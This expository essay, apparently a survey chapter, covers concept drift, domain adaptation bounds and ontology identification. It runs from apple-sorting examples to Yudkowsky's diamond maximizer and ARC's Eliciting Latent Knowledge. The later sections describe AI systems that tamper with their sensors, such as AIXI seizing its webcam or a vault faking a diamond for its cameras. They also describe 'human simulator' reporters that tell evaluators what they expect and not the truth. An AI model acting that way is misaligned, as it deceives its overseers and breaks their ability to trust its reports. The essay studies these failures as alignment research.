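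Suppose the apple sorter has made 50 mistakes in 1,000 apples and p + s has never been lower. Then p_min is 0.05 and s_min is 0.0069, so the warning level is 0.0638 and the drift level is 0.0707. The buyer now switches from U.S. Fancy to the stricter Extra Fancy, and the sorter starts getting one apple in four wrong. p + s passes the warning level about 35 apples after the switch and the drift level about 71 apples after it. The method then trains a new classifier using only the apples since the warning. If p + s had fallen back before reaching the drift level, the method would have treated the warning as a false alarm.

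In a test on artificial data with abrupt changes, the method cut a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2%. On records from an Australian electricity market, a decision tree trained on all the earlier data had an error rate of 18.7% when predicting the last day's price movements. With drift detection, its error rate was 10.4%, which matched the best result Gama and colleagues found by trying every possible starting week for the training data.

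Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, doubt that such results show a detector finding drift. In real data nobody knows when drift happened, so nobody can check the alarms. Frequent alarms also mean frequent retraining on fresh data, which alone can improve accuracy. On 11 streams of real or semi-real data, they found that ordinary classifiers retrained at fixed intervals often beat those built to detect drift. On electricity prices, repeating the previous label was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a simple classifier with Gama and colleagues' detector.

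The Drift Detection Method also needs the right answer for each apple soon after the sorter has judged it. Khan and Sadaoui describe detectors that don't need these answers and instead compare the inputs from two periods, for example with Kullback–Leibler divergence. But Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that such detectors can find only changes in P(X). If the buyer switches grade and the apples stay the same, the switch doesn't affect the camera's data, so these detectors miss it.

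### Reweighting old examples

A standard correction for covariate shift weights the error on each kind of input by that input's new share of the data. Suppose the share of green apples rises from 10% to 60%, and the sorter gets 2% of red apples and 20% of green apples wrong. Its overall error rises from 3.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%) to 12.8% (0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20%), although it is no worse at judging either colour.

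Importance weighting gives each old example a weight equal to its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old. A green apple gets 0.6/0.1 = 6 and a red one gets 0.4/0.9 = 4/9. Among 1,000 old apples, the sorter misjudged 18 red ones and 20 green ones. With the weights, these count as 18 × 4/9 + 20 × 6 = 128 mistakes, which correctly predicts the new error of 12.8% without any new labels. An engineer can also retrain the sorter with these weights, so that a mistake on a green apple counts 13.5 times as much as a mistake on a red one and training gives priority to accuracy on green apples.

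The weights make the old data less informative, because a few green apples now carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 1,000 weighted apples are about as informative as 265 unweighted ones. If the old data had contained no green apples, their weight would be 0.6/0, which is undefined, and the method would fail.

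Weighting also depends on the right answers staying the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives two cases that show how much this matters. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and a classifier can only choose a threshold, accepting everything below it and rejecting everything above. In one case, the old inputs are spread evenly, and the right answer is "accept" below 0.7, "reject" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "accept" again above 0.9. The best threshold is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth wrong.

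The new inputs all lie above 0.9. If the right answer there is still "accept", the old threshold gets every new input wrong, and reweighting fixes this by moving the threshold to 1. But if the right answer there has become "reject", the old threshold gets every new input right, and reweighting makes every answer wrong. The learner has the same labelled old data and unlabelled new data in both cases, so it can't determine whether to reweight.

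### A bound on the error in a new domain

Domain adaptation is the study of how to make a model trained in one setting, the source domain, work in another, the target domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a function that gives the right labels. Their best-known result limits how badly a classifier h from a class of classifiers H can do in the target domain:

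ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates in the source and target domains. The second term, half the HΔH-divergence, measures how different the inputs are in the two domains. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees in the source domain and how often it disagrees in the target domain. The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

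To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most ½ d_HΔH higher than in the source domain, where it is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

An engineer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. With finite samples, the bound needs a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues avoided Kullback–Leibler divergence because estimating it accurately from finite samples requires assumptions about the distributions. De Blanc could use that measure for his map φ because his agent already had the probabilities in both models.

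To apply the bound, suppose a sorter measures only the depth of an apple's deepest bruise, and every classifier in H has the form "reject if deeper than t". In the source domain, depths are spread evenly from 0 to 8 mm, and the buyer orders U.S. Fancy, which allows bruises up to 4.8 mm deep. The sorter uses t = 5 mm, so it wrongly packs the apples between 4.8 and 5 mm, or 2.5% of the total.

A rougher picking crew then raises the share of apples with bruises deeper than 4 mm from 50% to 60%, with depths still spread evenly within each half of the range. Two thresholds classify an apple differently only if its bruise depth lies between them, so half the divergence is the largest change in the share of apples in any range of depths, which is 0.1, for the range from 4 to 8 mm. A threshold of 4.8 mm makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero. The bound on target error is 2.5% + 10% + 0 =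 12.5%, and the actual error is 3%.

Now suppose the original crew stays and the buyer switches to Extra Fancy, which allows only 3.2 mm. The inputs haven't changed, so the divergence is zero. But any threshold has a combined error of at least 20% across the two grades, because one fifth of the apples lie between 3.2 and 4.8 mm. The bound is 2.5% + 0 + 20% = 22.5%, which equals the sorter's new error, since it now wrongly packs everything from 3.2 to 5 mm.

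So λ grows when the meaning of a label changes, and it is the one term an engineer can't estimate without labels from the target domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected labels to differ little between domains in practice, and concentrated on measuring the divergence. That may be reasonable in their example, where a spam filter moves from one user to another, if the two users mostly agree about what spam is.

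Many later methods are designed to reduce the divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a common design in which one part of a system is trained to tell the domains apart while another learns a representation that makes this difficult. This design would not help the sorter whose buyer changed grades, because the inputs already match. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that it can also do harm, because a representation that makes the domains look alike may discard information needed to predict the labels.

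### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that no learner without target labels can avoid needing both a small divergence and a small λ. Even if covariate shift holds and one of the two quantities is arbitrarily small, any such learner can fail when the other is large. For every such learner and any amount of data, some labelling of the target inputs gives it an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. If both quantities are small, ordinary learning from the source data is enough.

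One of their examples places n source points and n target points alternately along a line. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point the label 1, and the classifiers are again thresholds. Half the divergence is only 1/n, so the two sets of inputs look almost the same to these classifiers, but λ is 1 − 1/n. Covariate shift holds, in a rather empty sense, because no point occurs in both domains and so no point has two different labels. (The paper prints the divergence as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ, where ξ is the gap between neighbouring points. Counting the points shows that these values are off by constant factors, which doesn't affect the argument.)

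The proof uses two labellings that agree on every source point and disagree on every target point. The learner receives the same data in either case. Whatever classifier it produces, its target errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

The low-enzyme apples described earlier present the same difficulty. More scans of unlabelled apples would not help the machine choose between "broken cell walls" and "browning".

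Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that these are worst cases, which real data rarely resemble, and study the average case instead. They assume that the source distribution, the target distribution and the labelling rule come from a known prior, which specifies how plausible each combination is. The best learner rules out every labelling rule that conflicts with the source data and gives each target input the label most probable under the remaining rules. Dong and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty about the target labels as an entropy and prove that it sets a lower limit on any learner's error.

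Suppose two rules for "bruised" fit all the old apples but disagree about 30% of the new ones. If the prior makes the rules equally plausible, the best possible learner will get 15% of the new apples wrong on average. If the prior gives one rule a probability of 0.9, the expected error falls to 3%. The average-case theory gives more hopeful results only because the prior supplies information that the data lack. Thomas Colthurst proposed a similar prior, over utility functions. Dong and colleagues don't say where their prior would come from.

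Other recent results replace the prior with assumptions about how the domains are related. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) shows that unlabelled target data can determine the distribution of target labels if, among other conditions, every class occurs in the target domain and no class's distribution of inputs is a weighted combination of the others'. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses several labelled source domains and assumes that the relations between labels and inputs vary across domains in only a few ways. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) considers source data from which a group is missing, as if the sorter had trained on both kinds of red apples but only on sound green ones. Accurate prediction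 is still possible if certain distributions are the same in both domains.

These conditions can be realistic when a domain changes in a familiar way. None of them would help with the buyer's new grade, because the unlabelled data is the same under the old and new rules.

Theorists have also refined the bound. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) separates error due to changed label frequencies from error due to changed inputs. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) relates error in an unseen domain to the number of training domains and the number of examples from each. But *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) finds the existing theory inadequate for models pre-trained on large general datasets, as most important models now are.

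### What this theory normally holds fixed

Nearly all of this work assumes one feature space. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues define both domains as distributions over the same set of inputs. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* describes spammers who change what counts as spam "within the current feature space".

The set of labels usually stays fixed too, though less strictly. *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments* (Elwell and Polikar, 2011) presents a method that allows classes to appear and disappear, and later experiments changed whole taxonomies of classes.

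The third thing the theory holds fixed is an outside source of right answers. Somebody labels the apples, even if the labels arrive late or only for the old data. When theorists prove that adaptation is impossible, they mean that the learner can't find out the right labels, which they assume exist. An agent in an ontological crisis may have no right answers to find, because its programmer may never have decided what the goal means in the new ontology.

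Some researchers in the field did ask where categories come from. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection, has sections on natural kinds and on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. The riddle is why people extend some categories to new cases and not others that fit past evidence equally well. This is close to the choice between broken walls and browning, though it concerns prediction and not what an agent should want.

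### Maps between feature spaces

Heterogeneous domain adaptation drops the assumption of a fixed feature space and deals with source and target data that have different features. The usual approach is to translate one set of features into the other, or both into a shared representation. Researchers use the term "evolving feature spaces" when the features change over time.

Hou, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams*, worked out the forest-sensor method mentioned earlier. They noted that concept drift, as other researchers studied it, never changes the number of features. During the overlap between old and new sensors, a program learns a matrix M that predicts the old readings from the new ones by minimising

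Σ ‖x_old − Mᵀx_new‖²,

the total squared error of the predictions. If each sensor gives one number, M is the sum of the products new × old divided by the sum of the squares of the new readings. Three apples with new readings of 1, 2 and 3 and old readings of 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0 give M = 27.9/14, or about 2. A later apple with a new reading of 2.5 therefore gets a reconstructed old reading of about 5, and the old classifier can judge it. The map runs from new to old, like de Blanc's φ, because the old classifier accepts only old readings.

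The program also trains a second classifier directly on the new readings and averages the two predictions. After each example it receives the true label and reduces the weight of whichever classifier did worse. Hou and colleagues proved that if the loss on each example is at most 1, the total loss over T examples exceeds that of the better classifier by at most √((T/2) ln 2). For 1,000 examples the bound is 18.6, or less than 0.02 per example.

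The old classifier helps most when new data are scarce. On one dataset of 690 examples, a classifier trained from scratch on the new features was right 76.7% of the time, and combining it with the old one raised this to 84.9%. When the features changed from English words to French ones in a collection of 18,758 news documents, the classifier trained from scratch reached 90.2%. The old one, working from reconstructed English features, reached only 84.9% even though it kept learning, and combining them gave 90.3%. The map between the features was bound to be inaccurate, because it was learned from only 50 overlapping documents, with more than 20,000 features in each language.

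The smaller datasets also favoured the method. Hou and colleagues had made the new features by multiplying the old ones by a random matrix, so the relation between the two was linear, as the method assumes. They collected one real dataset, in which new radio aerials replaced old ones that tracked moving goods, and the method did about as well on it as the best alternative.

*Storage Fit Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (2020) extends the method to streams where some examples have no label. It describes finding a relationship between the old and new features as the fundamental idea of all such methods. *MARLINE* (2025) applies this idea to concept drift, projecting each new example onto an old concept so that classifiers trained on that concept can label it. *Extension OL-MDISF* (2025) links numerical and categorical features in a shared hidden space, using a statistical model of how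 they depend on one another. *Haphazard Inputs as Images in Online Learning* (2025) handles features that come and go without any pattern by turning whichever ones are available into an image, so the learner always gets an input of the same form.

An agent that replaces its ontology could use Hou and colleagues' method by running both models on the same apples for an overlap period and learning to predict the old model's probability of "bruised" from the new model's cells. This simple form of utility rebinding would probably work well on familiar apples. But the agent would learn only from the apples that came down the belt during the overlap. If none belonged to the low-enzyme cultivar, the learned map would depend on an arbitrary choice between broken walls and browning.

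*Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) describes a case closer to a rule that loses its terms. Its system writes clinical prediction rules as an explicit program. When a hospital stops recording some variables and starts recording others, the system deletes references to the old variables, computes statistics for the new ones, and uses a language model to interpret them. It then revises the program, adding new variables where the data support them. The system can delete a term without translating it because the outcome it predicts stays the same, and patients' records can be used to check whether the revised rules still predict that outcome. If the missing term were part of the definition of a good outcome, those records could not be used to check whether the revision was right.

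## Ontology identification, from the diamond maximizer to eliciting latent knowledge

To study how a goal's terms can lose their meaning, Yudkowsky chose a goal with the plainest definition he could find. His diamond maximizer is an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. He gives it unlimited computing power and no rivals to set other difficulties aside. Even then, he argues, nobody knows how to write the program, because the programmers would have to find "diamond" in whatever model of the world the AI ends up using.

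### Looking for diamonds inside a program

The hypotheses of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, are computer programs. To make it pursue diamonds instead of reward, its designers would need a rule for counting the diamonds in each program. They can interpret a program's output, because it has to match the stream of bits from AIXI's webcam, but the program can produce that output in any way. A program that predicts well might model every atom in the room in a format nobody could recognise. In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, the program simulates a whole universe, finds an advanced civilisation that evolved there, and gets it to predict AIXI's next observation. A rule for counting diamonds would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts.

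Telling AIXI to maximise pictures of diamonds would avoid this search but would give AIXI a reason to take over its own webcam, much as de Blanc's temperature agent might heat a box around its thermometer.

The designers could instead limit the agent to hypotheses they understand. Suppose they allow only simulations of classical atoms, in which a carbon atom always appears as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond in any hypothesis by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. Yudkowsky also lets the agent know how light in each simulated universe reaches its webcam.

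Such an agent can never abandon its ontology, as the reader of Armstrong's post pointed out. Once it has seen the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that still fits is a classical universe containing an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. On that hypothesis, the diamonds in people's rings are only data in the computer, so the agent gives them no value. It tries to make diamonds outside the simulation, in a universe that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

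Adding quantum universes to the hypotheses would not help if the utility function still counted only fundamental carbon atoms. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h) U(h, a),

where P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h and U(h, a) is the utility of taking action a if h is true. A hypothesis with zero probability adds nothing to the total for any action. A hypothesis in which every action has the same utility adds the same amount to every total. Neither can affect the choice. An agent that was 99.9999% sure it lived in a quantum universe would therefore act entirely on the remaining one chance in a million.

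A person who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and count those instead. Getting an agent to do the same is a case of utility rebinding, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. This is a little unfair to de Blanc, whose map φ is a candidate, though it covers only finite state models and would not help here.

Designers could write the goal in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about these for less than a century and may yet replace the theory. Yudkowsky also expects the problem to arise long before an AI discovers any new physics. An agent with limited computing power can't model every atom, so it would need something like a map with several levels, reasoning about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent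 diamonds well before it found a new theory of matter, and the goal would then need rebinding to the new representation. The apple sorter faced the same problem when it moved from apples to cells.

His main suggestion is to restrict the agent to models in a language its designers can read, such as one that lists a model's categories and their causal relations. The winning model might already contain diamond as, for example, category 803,844. A program could search for it by description, as something bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. It could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If several categories matched, the agent could ask its programmers. But it would first have to find the programmers in its model, and if its goal described them as made of carbon atoms, it would have the same problem identifying them as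 it had with diamond.

### When translation is a value judgement

Even a good description of carbon leaves some cases open. An ordinary carbon nucleus, carbon-12, has six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons and forms the same chemical bonds. The atomic model represented both as 6, so the old goal didn't distinguish between them. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether a crystal containing carbon-14 is fully diamond, and further experiments won't settle the question.

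Yudkowsky's more serious example is the chimpanzee. People care about persons, and most of the beings they meet are clearly persons or clearly not. Suppose someone rewrites "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no recursive language. People could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether chimpanzees fall under the rewritten category, so whoever rewrites it is deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

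This makes a purely technical solution to utility rebinding unlikely, at least for goals people care about. Yudkowsky suggests separating out a formal part of the problem. A solution to that part would map "carbon" to at least carbon-12 and identify doubtful cases so the agent could ask about them.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Ten years after de Blanc's paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem for systems trained on data. It was written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) and said that many researchers had raised similar problems in the previous decade.

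"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A trained network, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best-looking result. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would look as good on camera as one that stops a thief.

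Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on the owner installing more cameras, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every camera. They also don't want the owner to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

Their alternative is to ask questions. If the predictor can predict what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, its internal calculations must reflect the tampering somehow. Engineers can add a second output, the reporter, that draws on those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to check.

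To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it and probabilities for each dependency. The two nets can have different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Real networks would be much messier, but a training method meant to work in every case has to work in this one.

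A reporter could do well in training in two ways. A *direct translator* computes the human variables from the predictor's variables. In this example, it finds the diamond among the points in space and reports which human category its location belongs to. A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
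|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like those in the top two rows, where both reporters are always right. They can't include cases like the last row, because the people labelling them would get them wrong. Nothing in the data therefore favours the direct translator, and labelling mistakes count against it. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training videos, the direct translator matches 99% of the labels and the human simulator matches all of them, so training will tend to favour the simulator.

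### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a better method by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world where that training produces a bad reporter. The builder loses if even one such world is plausible. They chose this strict standard because they fear methods that work on today's systems could stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find new ones.

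The builder's next idea is to have a person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the videos. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers three and uses one of them, while a viewer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated the viewer would now make mistakes in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons in human terms but more thoroughly than any viewer, checking all hundred flaws. It gives the right answers in training but still misses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors no human knows.

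To close this gap, the builder has AI assistants teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases. The breaker replies that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold might take far less computation to train than one that can also explain the folding. The builder isn't allowed to use much more computation than the original system needed, because developers might otherwise choose the unsafe version. Within that limit, the assistants might not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned.

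The builder then proposes to search directly for the changes to the human Bayes net that would most improve people's predictions, and to have people adopt the result. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of search imitative generalization. It removes the gap between science and training, but the best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could have an ontological crisis themselves, in which they predict the footage extremely well but have no idea how to label the diamond as present or missing.

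Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless. They compare it to receiving the source code of a simulation of our own universe, along with a program that turns it into video. Working out the code from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but by comparing the code they were given with the video, people might find the parts that correspond to everyday objects in a few years. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it, but Christiano and colleagues lack a procedure for recognising it that works for any net.

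### What ARC means by ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the trained model simply does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. ELK also covers predictors that do something more complicated, such as running their own search in pursuit of some goal, a difficulty they call learned optimization. They were very unsure how the remaining difficulty of ELK divides between the two, and could not say whether ontology identification was 50% of it or 5%.

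"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes three kinds of mismatch between how an AI and people model the world. The AI may model the world at a deeper physical level than people do, using atoms where people use solid objects. This case is close to the diamond maximizer, and the report considers it useful for examples but unlikely in practice. The AI may also work at a higher level, predicting events from principles of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs or wishes. The report's main concern is messy mismatches, where the AI's terms are neither higher nor lower level than human ones and may not look like concepts at all. Its example is large language models, whose internal workings include some structures that people recognise and many that they don't.

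Yudkowsky and ARC thus agree that new physics is a poor example of where problems will first arise. The messy case is harder than either carbon-14 or de Blanc's corridor, because nobody can start by listing the new model's states and asking which old state each one resembles.

### Penalising the bad reporter

When both reporters answer the training questions perfectly, engineers could add a regularizer, which is a penalty for some feature of the reporter other than its mistakes. Training would then favor the reporter with the smaller penalty.

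Penalising complexity is a natural approach, because a human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while a translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator may grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 lines of code and the translator takes 200 for each layer of abstraction between human terms and the predictor's. The translator is shorter with three layers, at 600 lines, but longer with six, at 1,200. Training a separate reporter for a single question makes the translator smaller, but it can still be larger than the simulator if the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues concede that physics limits the number of layers, but they find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks.

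A penalty on computation time favors the translator only if looking up an answer takes less computation than simulating a human. The simulator must run the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the lookup may be slow. A translator that had to read only a thousandth of them would take ten billion steps, so the penalty would favor a simulator that needed one billion.

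The comparison is closer than this suggests, because some inferences are extremely hard. If the training questions required them, the simulator would have to do a lot of computation, while the translator could copy the results from the predictor. The translator's advantage might also grow as the predictor did. But suitable questions are hard to find. Decoding an encrypted message is hard enough, but the predictor probably couldn't do it either, so the question would favour neither reporter. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could make this penalty work.

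ARC later held a contest for new ideas. One entry, described in ARC's *ELK prize results*, proposes rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake, while a direct translator gives different ones. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random.

### Does ELK assume its own solution?

Some critics say ELK relies on an assumption that its worst-case approach should rule out. ELK allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien, but assumes that it has knowledge of the diamond and uses this knowledge to make predictions. The critics argue that this requires the diamond to be a natural concept for both people and the predictor. Otherwise, people might find no natural difference between a translator and a simulator, and might have to learn all of the predictor's knowledge before they could define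 the translator.

The critics add that two systems can track the same object using methods that work for different reasons. One might follow a footballer with a GPS device, which works because people move continuously. Another might read the sports news, which works because matches are scheduled in advance. Both would have something corresponding to his location, but they might share little else that could help translate between them.

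Christiano and colleagues explicitly make an assumption of this kind. They expect each variable in the human Bayes net to correspond to some function of the predictor's variables. They also list signs that together would strongly suggest that a model knew its answer was wrong. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question and improves its predictions by doing so. The function or feature could involve millions of variables, so neither idea requires a single variable for "diamond". ARC's researchers have said that the translator may be very complex, but they don't expect it to be arbitrarily complex compared with the predictor. They hope that learning the two together will not be much harder than learning the predictor alone. So the objection seems right that some overlap between ontologies is necessary, but it doesn't show that the overlap must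 be large.

In practice the overlap might still be large, because language models learn from human writing and may pick up human concepts from it. This is a reason for optimism about current systems, but a weaker one for systems that learn mainly from other data or come to understand things no human has written about.

Other researchers argued that a fully automated solution would have implausibly strong consequences. They imagined a method that takes the answers to a question in easy cases and finds a reporter that never says "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly says "yes" in at least one new case. People could add the new cases to the easy set and run the method again. If it kept working, repeating it could eventually answer the question in every case, including ones where people would have to revise their concepts.

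How people revise a concept depends on what they want it for. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog looks healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. A reporter that answered "yes" about the diamond and "no" about the dog would need information about what people value in each. The easy questions were purely factual, so it's unclear where that information would come from. The researchers concluded that such a method probably can't exist, though they said they had no formal proof.

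Readers found several gaps. Repeating a method can't create information, so either the easy cases already settle the hard ones or one of the two guarantees must eventually fail. The process could also add new cases forever without reaching all of them. With a more realistic guarantee, the risk of a mistake would accumulate over rounds. If each round were 99% safe and the errors were independent, a hundred rounds would have only a 37% chance of containing no mistake.

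The most important reply is that Christiano and colleagues at ARC limit themselves to narrow ELK, which covers only straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. A reporter could label a diamond "ambiguous" if someone had taken it apart and rebuilt it, and a planner could avoid plans that lead to such cases. This sets aside the carbon-14 problem without solving it. The dog case is more troubling, because someone who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules would not realise that it was unusual. They would need to ask whether the dog could eat, as well as whether it was healthy.

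### Concepts that any good model must contain

If some concepts turned up in every good model of the world, translation would be possible at least for those. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this must happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Each latent must mediate between the observables, which means it accounts for the whole connection between them, so that someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.

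Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines it, and so does X₂ alone. They call a latent with both properties a natural latent.

To prove this, suppose X₁ and X₂ each determine Λᴬ. Then Λᴬ is information they share. Bob's latent must capture everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, looking at it again reveals nothing more about X₂. Alice's guarantee therefore requires X₁ to determine her latent. By the same argument, X₂ must determine it too.

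Temperature is one of their examples. Two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be found by measuring either one. Once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no information about the details of the other. Any model that explains why detailed measurements of the two portions agree must therefore contain the temperature in some form. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal concerned temperature and whose new ontology had no atoms.

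The apple sorter shows when the guarantee no longer applies. Among ordinary apples, broken cell walls and browning each reveal a bruise, so "bruised" is roughly a natural latent between them. In the low-enzyme cultivar, the flesh stays pale even when the cell walls are broken, so colour no longer reveals the damage and the redundancy condition fails.

Real latents usually satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. Seeing the second batch leaves, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which was more common in the first. Any latent that fully explains the connection between the batches must then leave at most twice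 that, or about 0.12 bits.

For the SmartVault, a small average error may not be good enough. Suppose two cameras watch the pedestal and, when both show a diamond, it is a perfect fake one time in a thousand. Each camera leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is real, so redundancy very nearly holds, and the theorem guarantees a translation with an error of at most about 0.023 bits. But because fakes are so rare, a latent that recorded only what the cameras show would also meet that standard, even though it would make the human simulator's mistake and classify every fake as real.

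Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to models with many latents. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that each latent has a label listing the observables it contributes to. For any group of observables, the theory compares the total information in all the latents that contribute to the group with the information in the group itself. A model scores well if the two are close for every group, which means it keeps no information where it isn't needed.

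Gillen and Chiang illustrate this with 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two pairs. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can describe the data correctly, but it scores badly on most groups. A model with separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each pair and the clusters' common shape scores much better. If two models have perfect scores, each latent in one is a function of the matching latent in the other and the broader latents above it. They show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result.

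Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, summarizes the claim as saying that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts. It is less clear how often real data meet the conditions. Eisenstat's own example involves sums of dice rolls, and in *Research directions in condensation* (2026) he asks for less artificial ones. He notes that even a tree and its branches cause difficulty, because the theory works best when large and small features are far apart in scale. For a random walk, two good models may divide time at different points, so that each latent in one corresponds to a few in the other. An agent could still translate a goal between such models, though less neatly than if each concept had a single counterpart.

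Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that this field occupies the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Mainstream machine-learning theorists work on a related question. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that a learner can recover hidden concepts from data, without assuming what kind of concepts they are, if the data include sufficiently diverse classes. If only some classes meet this condition, comparing them can still identify some of the concepts.

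### What feedback alone cannot guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turned ARC's informal argument into theorems. It represents the world, the agent and the agent's evaluator, which may be a person or a system, as a causal diagram. The paper defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. Its version of the human simulator is the *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct.

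If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and an agent can learn the pattern in them, then every agent that gets the best possible score is an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would lose marks whenever the evaluator was wrong.

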